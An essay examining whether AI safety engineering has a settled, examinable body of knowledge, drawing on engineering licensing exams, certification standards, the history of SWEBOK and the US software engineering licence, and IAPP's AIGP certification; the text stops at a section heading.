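# Whether AI safety engineering has a body of knowledge that can be examined

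## What an examinable body of knowledge is

In the professions, a body of knowledge is a published account of what competent practitioners in a field know. People in the field agree on it and maintain it through an open process. Licensing exams in older professions such as civil engineering are based on one. AI safety engineering, the technical work of finding, measuring and reducing the harm that an AI system may do, has practitioners, employers, courses and a large research literature, but no licensing exam. It is an open question whether its knowledge is settled enough to base one on.

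That question became practical in 2026. In July Illinois enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in the safety of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). An opinion piece in The Korea Times, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), noted that no licence, certification, registry or board exists to establish that competence. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, and that the heads of leading AI companies had committed to evaluation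 by outside auditors. All of this assumes that someone can tell a qualified evaluator from an unqualified one.

### Licences, certifications, certificates and registers

A licence is legal permission to do work that a person or firm may not do without it. Certification is voluntary, so an uncertified person may do the same job. The credential only shows clients and employers that its holder has met a published standard. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence adds, in *Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010), that the certifier must assess people independently of any course, the credential must lapse unless the holder renews it, and holders must be subject to a disciplinary policy.

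For a certificate of completion, the provider teaches a course, tests people on it and gives those who pass a certificate, usually with no expiry date. The Institute calls this an assessment-based certificate and distinguishes it from a certificate of attendance, which proves only that somebody attended. Registration requires even less, since it puts a name on an official list. California will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists requirements that include business details, a description of services and any certifications already held, but no exam.

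The important difference between the credentials for this question is where their content comes from. A course provider works out what its participants or their industry need, writes learning outcomes and tests those. It can do this even in a subject where experts disagree about nearly everything. A certifier has to start from a formal study of an occupation, so it needs an occupation to study and practitioners who broadly agree on what the work takes. The Institute makes this distinction less sharp in one case, saying that if a provider promotes its certificate for hiring or regulation, its test should be legally defensible too.

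A body of knowledge also differs from textbooks, standards and codes of ethics in that it states what a person should know. It often refers to textbooks and standards for the detail. A textbook gives its authors' account of a subject, and they are free to argue for their own view and never revise the book. A standard sets requirements for a product, process or organisation, and a firm can meet many of them without any one employee understanding the reasons for them. A code of ethics covers conduct, such as honesty, conflicts of interest and the duty to report danger, but doesn't explain how to calculate a failure rate.

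People use the term loosely, though. IAPP, a membership body for privacy professionals, uses "body of knowledge" in its *AIGP Candidate Handbook 2023* (2023) to mean the document that lists the topics on its AI governance exam and the number of questions on each. Most exam developers would call that a blueprint. The distinction matters because anyone can write a blueprint quickly, so having one does not show that a field has a body of knowledge.

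### Making a professional exam

US states license engineers partly based on exams from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), a non-profit organisation. NCEES starts with a job analysis, a survey of practitioners about the tasks and knowledge their work requires. NCEES (2024) told the environmental engineers it surveyed that this was the "first and most important step" in developing their exam. For the civil engineering exam, according to the trade magazine ENR, a panel of experts from each discipline worked with a psychometrician, a specialist in testing, to write a survey on how much each topic matters to competent practice. A second committee used the replies to draw up a content outline, and an in-house team wrote questions from it. The replies indicated that civil engineers had become specialists, so NCEES dropped the section of questions that candidates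 in all five disciplines used to answer.

A job analysis needs a settled population to survey, and NCEES is strict about this. It will not add an exam in a new engineering discipline unless an accredited degree programme already covers the subject, a national professional or technical society agrees to support the exam, and at least ten of its member licensing boards show a need for it. A more fundamental limit is that the survey records what practitioners do and think important, and they can be wrong. For example, a job analysis of European physicians in 1800 would have ranked bloodletting highly.

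The blueprint, which NCEES calls a specification, turns the survey into a list of knowledge areas and gives each a weight. On the civil exams, the weights divide 80 questions among the areas. How the marks combine matters as much as the weights, because a candidate who misses every question in a small topic can still pass. NCEES (2026) cautions that a pass on its Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which candidates usually take early in their careers, shows "an average minimum competency across the exam as a whole" and does not denote competence in every subject. In a safety field, not knowing one small topic could lead to an accident.

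The next step is to write the questions. In the handbook edition in force from April 2024, IAPP describes a common format, with a clearly written question, one correct or best answer, and three plausible wrong ones. That exam had 100 questions, 15 of them unscored. Exam developers commonly use unscored questions to try out new material on candidates before it counts toward results.

Then somebody has to decide how many right answers are enough. Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018), in *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs*, name the Angoff family of methods as the most widely used in credentialing. A panel of experts first agrees on a portrait of the minimally qualified candidate, the person who only just deserves the credential. Each judge then goes through the exam and estimates, for every question, the probability that such a candidate would answer it correctly. Here is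 an invented exam of five questions with three judges:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | 3.30 | 3.25 | 3.05 | 3.20 |

The panel expects the minimally qualified candidate to answer 3.2 of the five questions correctly, or 64 percent. On an 80-question exam of the same difficulty, that comes to 51.2, so the governing board would set the passing score at 51 or 52, or depart from the recommendation for its own reasons. Real panels rate the questions in at least two rounds, and between rounds the judges discuss the questions on which their ratings differed widely.

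Fabrey and colleagues write that psychometricians sometimes call the resulting pass mark "arbitrary but not capricious", meaning that it has a rational basis, but usually no outside criterion could prove one pass mark more correct than another. The method also depends heavily on the panel. Most judges on an established exam already hold the credential and have met plenty of borderline candidates. NCEES can describe the person it has in mind as an engineer intern with four years of experience. A field without credentials has to choose its first judges some other way, and different founders would choose different judges.

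A pass mark means little unless scores are reliable, meaning consistent across sittings, versions of the exam and examiners. Reliability depends a good deal on the exam's length. Suppose a candidate knows the answers to exactly 64 percent of a very large pool of questions, and the exam draws 80 of them at random. The expected score is 51.2, with a standard deviation of √(80 × 0.64 × 0.36), or about 4.3 questions, which is 5.4 percentage points. With only 20 questions, the standard deviation would be 10.7 percentage points, and many more candidates near the pass mark would pass or fail by luck. Versions also differ slightly in difficulty. NCEES adjusts for this by converting the number of correct answers into a scaled score, and it sets no quota of passes.

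Finally, the content goes out of date. According to ENR, NCEES generally updates its specifications every five to seven years. The work itself is also slow. The update of the civil exams began in 2019 and took effect in April 2024. An AI exam on the same timetable could well have been based on a survey of people who had never seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

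ISO/IEC 17024, *Conformity assessment*, is the international standard for organisations that certify people. Its third edition, published in March 2026, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". It makes certification conditional on a certification scheme, which is a set of rules that specifies the competence criteria for an occupation and the method for assessing them. It also has clauses on examinations, recertification, appeals, complaints and the withdrawal of certificates.

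The draft of this edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), requires the certification body to make its own decisions on who gets and keeps the credential, without delegating them. The body must look for conflicts of interest continually and give interested parties balanced participation. The draft treats selling training alongside certification as a threat to impartiality, so a body that does both must keep the two processes independent. It may not make its own course the only route to the exam where an equivalent exists, or suggest that taking the course will make certification easier. Examiners must know the field, and the body must monitor whether their judgements are reliable and fair. A new clause requires certifiers that use AI in their own process to validate its outcomes with subject-matter experts and keep it under human oversight.

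These requirements apply to the certifier's conduct. The scheme sets the competence criteria, and the certification body can itself own the scheme. A well-run body could therefore satisfy the standard with an exam on a doctrine that later turns out to be false. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 is good evidence that an exam is fair but weak evidence that its content is worth knowing. According to the standard's introduction, certification is not always justified, and other forms of qualification are sometimes more suitable.

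### Do scores predict results in practice?

Medicine has unusually good data on this, because hospitals record deaths and the attending physician. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini and colleagues, 2014) covers 60,958 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania between 2003 and 2009 for heart attack or congestive heart failure. The attending physicians were 2,525 graduates of foreign medical schools who had all taken the clinical knowledge test of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The researchers compared the physicians' scores with deaths in hospital, adjusting for severity of illness and for characteristics of the physician and the hospital. Each extra point was associated with 0.2 percent lower mortality (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 0.4), and an extra standard deviation, roughly 20 points, was associated with 4 percent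 lower mortality.

*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with later data. It covered 150,907 patients with five common conditions and 1,744 physicians, this time including graduates of US schools, and used a composite of scores from the exam's parts. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 percent lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). About 2.7 percent of the patients died, so this means roughly 25 deaths per thousand patients instead of 26.6. Board certification, a voluntary credential on top of the licence, did not significantly predict mortality in the same models, though the estimate was in the direction of lower mortality for certified physicians.

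This evidence is decent but limited. The studies are observational, and physicians with high scores may end up in better-run hospitals, which adjustment only partly accounts for. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* notes that the 2014 authors implied a causal link without directly discussing causality. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops the exam, carried out the 2025 study. Practising physicians have already passed, so a relationship between their scores and outcomes cannot show where the pass mark belongs. AI safety is nowhere near having even this much evidence. No public record connects what individual safety engineers know with the harm their systems later do.

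### Four tests and two sample questions

An examinable body of knowledge must meet four conditions, which follow from how exams work and how they go wrong. These conditions were written for this reference and do not come from a standards body.

- Agreed content: practitioners from different employers and schools of thought would draw up roughly the same list of what a competent person knows.
- One defensible answer per question: qualified people, working separately, would pick the same answer and could justify it to a candidate who appeals.
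- Evidence that the knowledge improves safety: there are measured grounds to think that people who apply it produce or approve less harmful systems.
- Content that outlasts the revision cycle: most of the answers stay right until the next edition of the exam, which in engineering means five to seven years.

A field can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Physicians in 1800, for example, had agreed content and, very probably, defensible answers about where to open a vein for bloodletting.

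An exam could describe an evaluation, a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, in which a model fails 3 of 200 trials. It could then ask for the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 percent confidence interval for the model's failure rate, given that the trials are independent and drawn at random from a fixed population of tasks. The observed rate is 1.5 percent. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more failures would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. These limits are 0.31 percent and 4.32 percent. The question has to name the method because other respectable methods give different limits. The Wilson interval, for example, starts at 0.51 percent. The simple normal approximation gives a lower limit of about minus 0.2 percent, which is impossible for a failure rate and would make a good wrong option in a multiple-choice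 question. When the question states the method and conditions, all competent candidates get the same answer, and that answer will still be correct in twenty years.

Two able engineers can accept every number in the previous paragraph and still disagree about whether this model is safe to release. Over a million uses, the interval corresponds to between about 3,100 and 43,000 failures. That may be fine if a failure is a clumsy translation, but even 3,100 is far too many if a failure is usable help with a weapon. The answer also depends on how closely the 200 tasks resemble real use, whether hostile users will look for the failures, what other safeguards are in place, and who bears the harm.

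An exam writer could make the question answerable by adding a rule, such as a company policy that permits release when the upper limit is below 5 percent. The answer is then yes, since 4.32 is less than 5. But the question now tests whether the candidate can apply a threshold, without settling whether 5 percent is a sensible one. Structural engineering relies on set rules in the same way. "Will this beam hold?" has an examinable answer because building codes fix the loads and margins, and those codes are based on long experience of buildings that stood or fell. Questions without a mathematically certain answer can also be examined. Candidates in medicine and law exams have to give the best response to a messy case, which works when a panel of experts agrees on one.

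### Four layers of work

"AI safety" covers several kinds of work, which may not do equally well on these tests. Organisational governance means managing a company's use of AI, including its policies, inventory of systems, risk assessments and legal duties. It is distinct from AI safety engineering, but much of the demand for credentials is in governance. Engineers who put machine learning into safety-critical products, such as cars and medical devices, have a narrower problem. Their system has a stated use and recognisable hazards, and they must show that a component whose behaviour comes from training data fails rarely enough.

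Frontier evaluation lacks that stated use. Evaluators try to find out whether a general-purpose model can, for example, break into computer networks, and how it behaves without exact instructions. Alignment goes a step further, to techniques meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, or to check whether it does.

Someone expert in one layer may be a beginner in the next. The Korea Times piece describes the consequence for Illinois: large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a stated framework, while specialised evaluation labs have technical depth but test models and do not attest compliance. A single exam in "AI safety" would have to average scores across the layers for both kinds of candidate, and that average could conceal that a candidate knows nothing about one of them. Each layer also includes different kinds of work. In frontier evaluation, for example,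 the same person often handles both the confidence interval and the release decision.

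## Software engineering: the SWEBOK guide and the licensing exam

Software engineers debated whether their field had a body of knowledge that could be examined about 25 years before the same debate began in AI safety. In the late 1990s they disagreed about methods, software was taking over functions in aircraft and medical devices, and a state licensing board wanted an exam. Two professional societies set out to agree on what a competent software engineer knows, and one of them withdrew. A US licensing exam was first offered in 2013, and NCEES, which ran it, dropped it after 2019. This history makes software the closest precedent for an exam in AI safety engineering. The people involved also left enough in writing to check most of their objections against what happened later.

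### Writing the guide

The name "software engineering" dates from a NATO conference in 1968. According to Seidman's *The Emergence of Software Engineering Professionalism*, the organisers meant it as a provocation, since it implied that software ought to have the theoretical foundations and practical disciplines of the older branches of engineering. Thirty years later, the field still had no agreed account of what those were. The two large US societies for computing professionals, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had been working together since 1993 to make the field a profession. Their joint committee hired a laboratory at the University of Quebec at Montreal to manage a Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge, or SWEBOK, because the job was too big for volunteers.

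*The Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (Bourque, Dupuis and colleagues, 1999) describes the editors' three-phase plan. Strawman was a quick draft, finished within nine months, that served as a model for organising the guide. Stoneman, due in spring 2000, would fill in the chapters and put them through three rounds of public review. Ironman would take another two or three years and draw on the experience of people who had tried the guide.

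The SWEBOK's editors called it a guide because they assumed that the knowledge already existed in textbooks, papers and standards, and they wanted agreement on which part of it was the core. They based a first outline on the 17 processes in an international standard for the software life cycle, and they recruited as advisers the people who had written three best-selling textbooks. The draft had ten knowledge areas. By the trial version of 2001 these were requirements, design, construction, testing, maintenance, configuration management (keeping track of versions and changes), engineering management, engineering process, tools and methods, and quality. One or two specialists were in charge of each area, and they had about ten pages to break it into topics, list reading for each topic and rate how deeply an engineer should know it.

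A topic had to be "generally accepted" to be included in the guide. The editors took their definition of the term from the Project Management Institute, which applied it to knowledge that is relevant to most projects most of the time and is widely agreed to be valuable and effective. From the start, they also used a more practical definition, under which a topic belonged in the guide if it should be in the study material for a licensing exam that graduates would take after four years of work. They also tried to anticipate what would be generally accepted in three to five years.

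This definition excluded advanced and research knowledge as too new, and specialised knowledge, meaning practices used only for certain kinds of software, as too narrow. The editors also listed seven related disciplines, including computer science, mathematics and systems engineering, that software engineers should know something about but whose content other groups would have to specify. One weakness of the definition is that it counts a practice as effective if enough people believe it is, without requiring evidence.

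The review was unusually open. Thirty-four experts had checked the breakdown of topics by April 1999, a larger group had answered detailed questionnaires by October, and the project posted the comments on its website. Dupuis, Bourque and Abran's *SWEBOK Guide* reports roughly 8,000 comments for the trial version, from close to 500 reviewers in over 40 countries. But these reviewers were a small, self-selected part of a worldwide profession.

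Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software testing expert, made this criticism in 2003 in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*. He pointed out that only about 340 people had voted on the draft. Just over 300 of them, or nearly nine in ten, approved it, and some of those were trainers and consultants who stood to make money from it. Kaner also admitted that he had read several drafts but chosen not to take part, because he didn't expect his comments to have much influence. When critics don't take part, a high approval rate only shows agreement among the people who did.

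### The ACM withdraws

Texas caused the break in 1998, when it became the first state to license software engineers and its board asked both societies for help with an exam. When an ACM advisory panel asked the board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers, they replied, "To assure the public safety." According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, a viewpoint article in the ACM's magazine, the panel then asked whether any exam could assure that whoever passed it was qualified to write programs that would never endanger the public, and to sign off designs as sound. The panel thought that nobody yet knew how to make such an exam. Software had no building codes, or even a vocabulary rich enough to discuss the structural integrity of a program.

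It is unreasonable to expect a licence to guarantee that engineers never endanger the public, and no licence does. NCEES claims only that people who pass its exams are minimally competent, and some bridges designed by licensed engineers have collapsed. The remark about building codes is much stronger, because software examiners had no comparable codes to check answers against.

In May 1999 the ACM Council opposed licensing "at this time" because it believed licensing was premature and wouldn't be effective against the problems of software quality and reliability (ACM, 2002). The same motion committed the ACM to developing a core body of knowledge, so the society still thought the content worth codifying.

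The advisory panel had been divided. Some members wanted to help with the exam because they expected states to license software engineers anyway, and some hoped starting to license people would make the field mature. The majority feared that the ACM's involvement would lull the public into thinking somebody knew how to assure its safety. Several Council members also worried that engineering bodies saw software engineers as a growing source of fees.

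The compromise lasted a year. The ACM set up two task forces, one under David Notkin on the body of knowledge and one under John Knight and Nancy Leveson on safety-critical software. After reviewing both reports, the Council withdrew from the joint committee in June 2000. It was concerned that helping Texas was becoming the committee's main activity, and called the effort toward licensing "misguided" for assuming that software engineering belonged in the Professional Engineer system. *So-Called Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)* (Ray, 2003) quotes the recommendations behind the decision, which advised the ACM not to support SWEBOK but to consider supporting other efforts to validate and codify basic knowledge in the field.

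### Which objections held up

*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) gives the fullest version of the ACM's case against licensing. Some of its objections concern the US licensing system more than software, and don't show that software lacks examinable content. Every Professional Engineer candidate first had to pass an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, including fluid mechanics, statics and thermodynamics. Studying those would leave little time for computer science, but a different licensing law could have dropped subjects like thermodynamics. Knight and Leveson also knew of no accredited undergraduate degree in software engineering in the US, but that changed within a decade.

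They also doubted that multiple-choice questions could test skill with safety-critical software. NCEES had given up other formats after candidates brought legal challenges over subjective marking, so every question needed one correct answer and demonstrably incorrect alternatives. NCEES later produced a multiple-choice exam in software engineering, so experts could write one, but far too few people took it for anyone to find out whether those with high marks built safer systems.

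They complained that NCEES typically took three years to update an exam, while parts of computing changed continually. Most states also granted licences for life, so somebody who graduated in 1970 and had learned nothing since would still count as qualified. That is a fair criticism of lifelong licences, but regular retesting would deal with much of it. Later editions of SWEBOK give some evidence on the separate question of how fast the core content goes out of date.

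The most damaging finding about SWEBOK concerned safety. Knight and Leveson wrote that its committee had explicitly excluded the special knowledge that safety-critical systems require, such as techniques for real-time software, which must respond within fixed time limits. In the task force's words, as Ray quotes them, the guide "dangerously excludes the most important knowledge required to build these systems". The exclusion follows from the rule that knowledge must apply to most projects most of the time, because most software isn't safety-critical. An exam based on the guide would therefore have omitted much of the knowledge needed to protect the public, even if it was promoted as a public safeguard.

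AI safety could easily repeat this mistake. A survey of everyone who works on it would favour the most common tasks, but only a few specialists may work on the most dangerous systems.

More fundamentally, Knight and Leveson wrote that there was no generally agreed, comprehensive body of knowledge for safety-critical software, and that researchers had done relatively little scientific evaluation of software engineering techniques. SWEBOK's review process could not substitute for that evaluation. Reviewers can report whether they find a practice sound and useful, but only measurement can establish whether projects that use it fail less often.

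### Kaner's malpractice argument

Critics also disliked what the guide did contain. Ray quotes Grady Booch, a prominent software designer, who called the version he had reviewed "misguided, naive, incoherent". Martin Fowler favoured agile development, in which a team builds software in short cycles and changes the plan as it learns what customers need. In *Swebok* (2003), he criticised the guide for separating design from programming and calling for a comprehensive requirements specification before development began. He believed the industry had several schools of thought and no widespread consensus yet.

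Kaner thought that such content would do harm once a licence depended on it. At the time, US courts consistently rejected malpractice suits against software engineers, because malpractice means failing to meet the standards of one's profession and software engineering was not a licensed profession. Licensing would remove that obstacle, and a court would then have to find out what the standards were. The text behind the licensing exam would be the obvious place to look. An engineer who had followed SWEBOK could cite it in defence, while one who had used a better method that conflicted with it would risk harsh criticism in court.

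Knight and Leveson extended the argument to insurers. If juries found certain conduct negligent, insurers would advise engineers against it and perhaps offer lower premiums to those who complied. Over time, courts and insurance companies could have more influence over good practice than engineers would. The insurance could also be expensive, with premiums in some professions as high as $50,000 a year.

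This is a good argument about incentives, and it applies to any field whose best methods are still changing. A mistaken legal standard does more harm than a mistaken exam question because it discourages everyone from trying something better. The argument remains a prediction, though, because the US exam produced too few licensed software engineers to test it. SWEBOK's editors had also written a partial defence into their definition, which a lawyer could quote to a jury. They explained that competent engineers should have generally accepted knowledge available, but that each project's needs determine whether to apply it.

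Kaner also gives little weight to the purpose of malpractice law. Someone harmed by bad software may be able to sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but that doesn't hold the engineer who cut corners to any professional standard. Licensing supporters could reasonably see more personal liability as a benefit, but it is difficult to enforce a standard before practitioners agree on it.

### The case for licensing, and Canada's version

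Public safety was still the Texas board's reason a decade later. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* quotes the board's deputy executive director, Lance Kinney, who called software engineering a critical component of many engineering projects. Other supporters pointed to traffic control systems and the electrical grid. In an IEEE Computer Society survey, two-thirds of software engineers in industry also supported a licensing exam.

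Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, argued that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in traditional engineering products, so the reasons for licensing engineers now applied to the people who wrote it. Engineers also use software to design other critical products, and an error in that software can make the product unsafe. These are strong reasons to want competent software engineers, but they don't show that an exam can identify who is competent, which the ACM doubted.

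Some supporters had other motives. One reader told Kaner that without licensing, all the work would move to India. Kaner answered that the document-heavy methods in SWEBOK make outsourcing easier, because distant organisations can communicate through the documents.

The best reply to the ACM came from Canada, where provincial and territorial associations license engineers. In February 2001 a national board formed a committee to define what software engineers must know. *The Software Engineering Body of Knowledge for Professional Engineering in Canada* (Dony, Botman and colleagues, 2002) divides this knowledge into a core that every software engineer has to study and a supplementary body of knowledge. The supplementary part covers greater depth in core subjects, specialities such as real-time design, and fields of application such as avionics and medical systems.

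Most of SWEBOK's subjects fitted into just one of the committee's nine core areas, software development. Another area, system reliability and safety, included failure modes, redundancy, fault tolerance, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and real-time constraints. The committee listed it separately to emphasise an engineer's obligation to produce safe systems. The ACM was therefore right that SWEBOK had left out essential safety knowledge, but this committee, working at about the same time, included a good deal of it.

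The Canadians also roughly measured agreement by comparing seven earlier lists across nine general areas. The lists were three exam syllabuses, a set of topics from Quebec's engineering body and the curricula of three accredited university programmes. Five areas, including software development and operating systems, appeared in all seven lists. Discrete mathematics, databases, and testing and reliability each appeared in five, and systems and control appeared in only two. Dony and colleagues saw significant agreement at the broadest level, which is reasonable, although the lists weren't fully independent because two of the exam syllabuses were provincial revisions of the third. Worryingly, two of the three exam syllabuses had no paper on testing and reliability, the area closest to safety.

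The Canadian committee conceded that the supplementary knowledge was "not currently well defined" and left it to later drafts. It could therefore specify what every software engineer should know about fault tolerance, but not what an engineer needs to know to write autopilot software. Knight and Leveson had argued that each industry would have to find its own mix of methods, and the Canadian result supports them on specialised knowledge.

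By 2008, according to Seidman, the Canadian provinces of Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia were nonetheless licensing software engineers. An accredited degree met the academic requirement there, and the technical exams were mainly for people without one. Because universities did most of the assessing, Canada depended less on a single national exam than the US did.

### What lasted in the guide

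After the ACM left, the IEEE Computer Society continued with SWEBOK, publishing the first full edition in 2004, version 3 in 2014 and version 4 in 2024. These editions show what happened to a codified core over two decades of rapid change in the field.

All ten knowledge areas from the 2001 trial version are still in the guide, and only one has been renamed, from "tools and methods" to "models and methods". The 2014 version added professional practice, engineering economics and the foundations of computing, mathematics and engineering, which covered some of what the original editors had left to related disciplines. IEEE Computer Society's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)* describes the three areas added in version 4: software architecture, software engineering operations and software security. The guide now has 18 knowledge areas.

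This is evidence that a core can last, but knowledge areas are broad enough to survive almost any change. "Software testing" would still be a sensible chapter title if every testing method changed. Within the areas, the editors of version 4 removed outdated subjects. They also worked agile methods and DevOps, in which software developers also help run the software, into several areas because both had spread widely since the previous edition. Fowler had complained about the treatment of agile methods in 2003, about two decades before they got this much space. Security did not get its own area until 2024. SEBoK's *An Overview of the SWEBOK Guide* attributes the addition to a pressing need to deal with cybersecurity as early as possible in development.

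The difference matters for an exam because candidates have to answer questions, not just recognise chapter titles. Black-box testing uses only a program's inputs and outputs, while white-box testing uses its code, and a question on that distinction had the same answer in 2001 as in 2024. But good engineers in 2001 would have disagreed about how complete the requirements should be before programming starts, and the official answer would probably have changed since. An exam limited to questions with lasting answers would have left out many of the decisions on which practitioners differ. Recent versions of the guide were also ten years apart, more than three times the exam cycle that Knight and Leveson had considered too slow for computing.

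### The knowledge study for the US exam

Texas originally licensed software engineers based on experience. In 2006 its board began to require an exam from every applicant, and since no software exam existed, applicants had to take one in another discipline. The board joined IEEE-USA, the IEEE Computer Society and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in asking NCEES for a software exam. Ten state boards supplied the letters of support that NCEES requires. Supporters could also cite many accredited degrees in software engineering, which Knight and Leveson had earlier found missing.

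Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton (2012), in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure*, reported the study on which the exam was based. A task force met in September 2010 and began with the job analysis for an existing voluntary certification. It drew up a survey of 138 professional activities and 48 items of knowledge or skill, which it piloted with 22 software professionals. Respondents rated how important each item was for a newly licensed engineer, with four to six years of experience, to practise in a way that protects public health, safety and welfare. The scale ran from 0, "of no importance", to 4, "very important". An item passed if its average was at least 2.50, halfway between moderately important and important.

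Of the 48 knowledge items, 44 passed, three were borderline and one failed. The committee kept one of the borderline items, for a total of 45. To set the exam weights, each member then proposed a percentage for every domain, and the members compared their figures with the survey averages and discussed the differences.

| Domain | Average share proposed in survey | Share set by committee | Questions |
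|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 14.4% | 17% | 14 |
| Design | 15.9% | 14% | 11 |
| Construction | 13.6% | 11% | 9 |
| Testing | 13.6% | 12% | 10 |
| Maintenance | 8.1% | 8% | 6 |
| Configuration management | 7.1% | 8% | 6 |
| Engineering processes | 9.5% | 8% | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 8.0% | 8% | 6 |
| Safety, security and privacy | 9.8% | 14% | 12 |

The committee gave safety, security and privacy considerably more weight than the survey did. That makes sense for a licence meant to protect the public, and it partly addresses the ACM's complaint about SWEBOK. Still, a candidate who missed all 12 questions on these topics could get 85 percent of the exam right.

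Respondents also disagreed more than the averages show. One would have given design 1 percent of the exam, and another 50 percent. At least one would have left out safety, security and privacy. Laplante and colleagues found very high agreement between groups defined by gender, years of experience and location, but the dispute over SWEBOK had been between schools of thought, such as agile and plan-driven development.

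The sample was weak too. The survey reached 4,386 valid email addresses and produced 323 complete replies, a response rate of 7.4 percent. Most of the addresses came from IEEE lists. Laplante and colleagues acknowledged that members of another organisation, such as the ACM, might have answered differently, and that opponents of licensing might have ignored the invitation. Their agreement would have meant the most. The study is decent evidence that IEEE members and others willing to help with a licensing exam agreed on its topics. It doesn't show that they would have agreed on the answers, and it has no data on whether the knowledge makes software safer.

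### Why so few people took the exam

The exam first took place in April 2013. It was an eight-hour, open-book exam with 80 multiple-choice questions, the same format as other Professional Engineer exams. Laplante and colleagues had warned that no one knew how many people would take it.

By early 2018, 81 candidates had taken the software exam over five sittings. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and the software exam was far below that. In February 2018, NCEES decided to end it after the April 2019 sitting.

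NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the software engineering exam had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017. The chemical engineering exam had 317, although the US has far more software developers than chemical engineers. Even naval architecture and marine engineering, a much smaller field than software, had 55.

The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone needed the licence. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company, and Knight and Leveson had predicted that the exemption would cover virtually everyone who writes safety-critical software. Tim Miller, director of exam services at NCEES, gave NSPE a similar reason, saying it is hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards aren't regulating the profession. He also noted that people had discussed how many software engineering graduates were taking the fundamentals exam, since those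 who skipped it were unlikely to take the professional one.

Low demand for the software exam doesn't mean that its content was bad. NCEES had previously discontinued its aeronautical engineering exam, and nobody would conclude that aeronautical engineers therefore lack an agreed body of knowledge. A large number of candidates wouldn't have proved that the software exam tested the right things either. If Texas had required a licence from every programmer in the state, thousands would have sat the same 80 questions, but the disagreements over method and the lack of evidence on safety would have been just as serious.

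The IEEE Computer Society had offered a voluntary certification, the Certified Software Development Professional, since 2002. Its exam had 180 questions, and candidates did not have to pass the fundamentals exam first. By 2008, Seidman reported, a little over 600 people across many countries held the certification. That is several times the number who ever took the licensing exam but tiny for the profession, so the thermodynamics in the fundamentals exam can't have been the main obstacle. Knight and Leveson had written that a voluntary credential succeeds only if most practitioners and employers accept or support it, and employers were evidently content to hire software engineers without one.

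AI safety may see demand much sooner, because the Illinois audit law will create some from 2028, whether or not the field has agreed by then on what auditors should know.

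## AI governance certificates: AIGP and Trusted AI Safety Expert

More than 4,000 people signed up for training toward the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification before anyone could sit the exam, according to IAPP (2024). The US licensing exam for software engineers drew 81 candidates in its first five sittings. IAPP sells the AIGP, so its figure is partly advertising, but demand for the AIGP is clearly much higher than it was for the software exam. Demand doesn't show whether the exam tests settled knowledge, or how much of that knowledge concerns safety. Both are fairly easy to check, because IAPP publishes the whole syllabus with a range for the number of questions on each part.

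### Who writes the AIGP

IAPP published the first version of the syllabus, which it calls a body of knowledge, in 2023. Doug Forman, its certification director, said so many people volunteered that his team finished much faster than usual. The team consulted specialists in privacy, law, ethics and computer science, and staff at IBM commented on drafts. In its account of the drafting, IAPP doesn't mention a job analysis, the step NCEES starts with.

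A volunteer board now updates the syllabus, writes the questions and approves the pass mark. IAPP's *AIGP Exam Development Board* lists 19 members, from employers such as Mastercard, Merck, Lockheed Martin and Google. Twelve hold at least one of IAPP's privacy credentials, and several are privacy officers or lawyers. One is a statistical modeller at an insurance company. None lists an employer that specialises in testing AI models. The members are well placed to write questions on data protection law and company policy, but less well placed to judge whether the answer to a question about red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) is correct.

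IAPP's *Exam Development Advisory Boards* requires board members to hold the credential, belong to IAPP and not serve on its training faculty. IAPP also has different experts develop the course and the exam, the kind of separation ISO/IEC 17024 calls for. The credential requirement is reasonable for an old exam, but in a new field it means that someone who thinks the syllabus is badly wrong must pass an exam on it before getting a vote. SWEBOK's editors drew complaints, but they took comments from critics as well as supporters. IAPP typically surveys practitioners for a job analysis every three years, which could correct the problem if the survey reaches people without the credential.

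### How the syllabus changed

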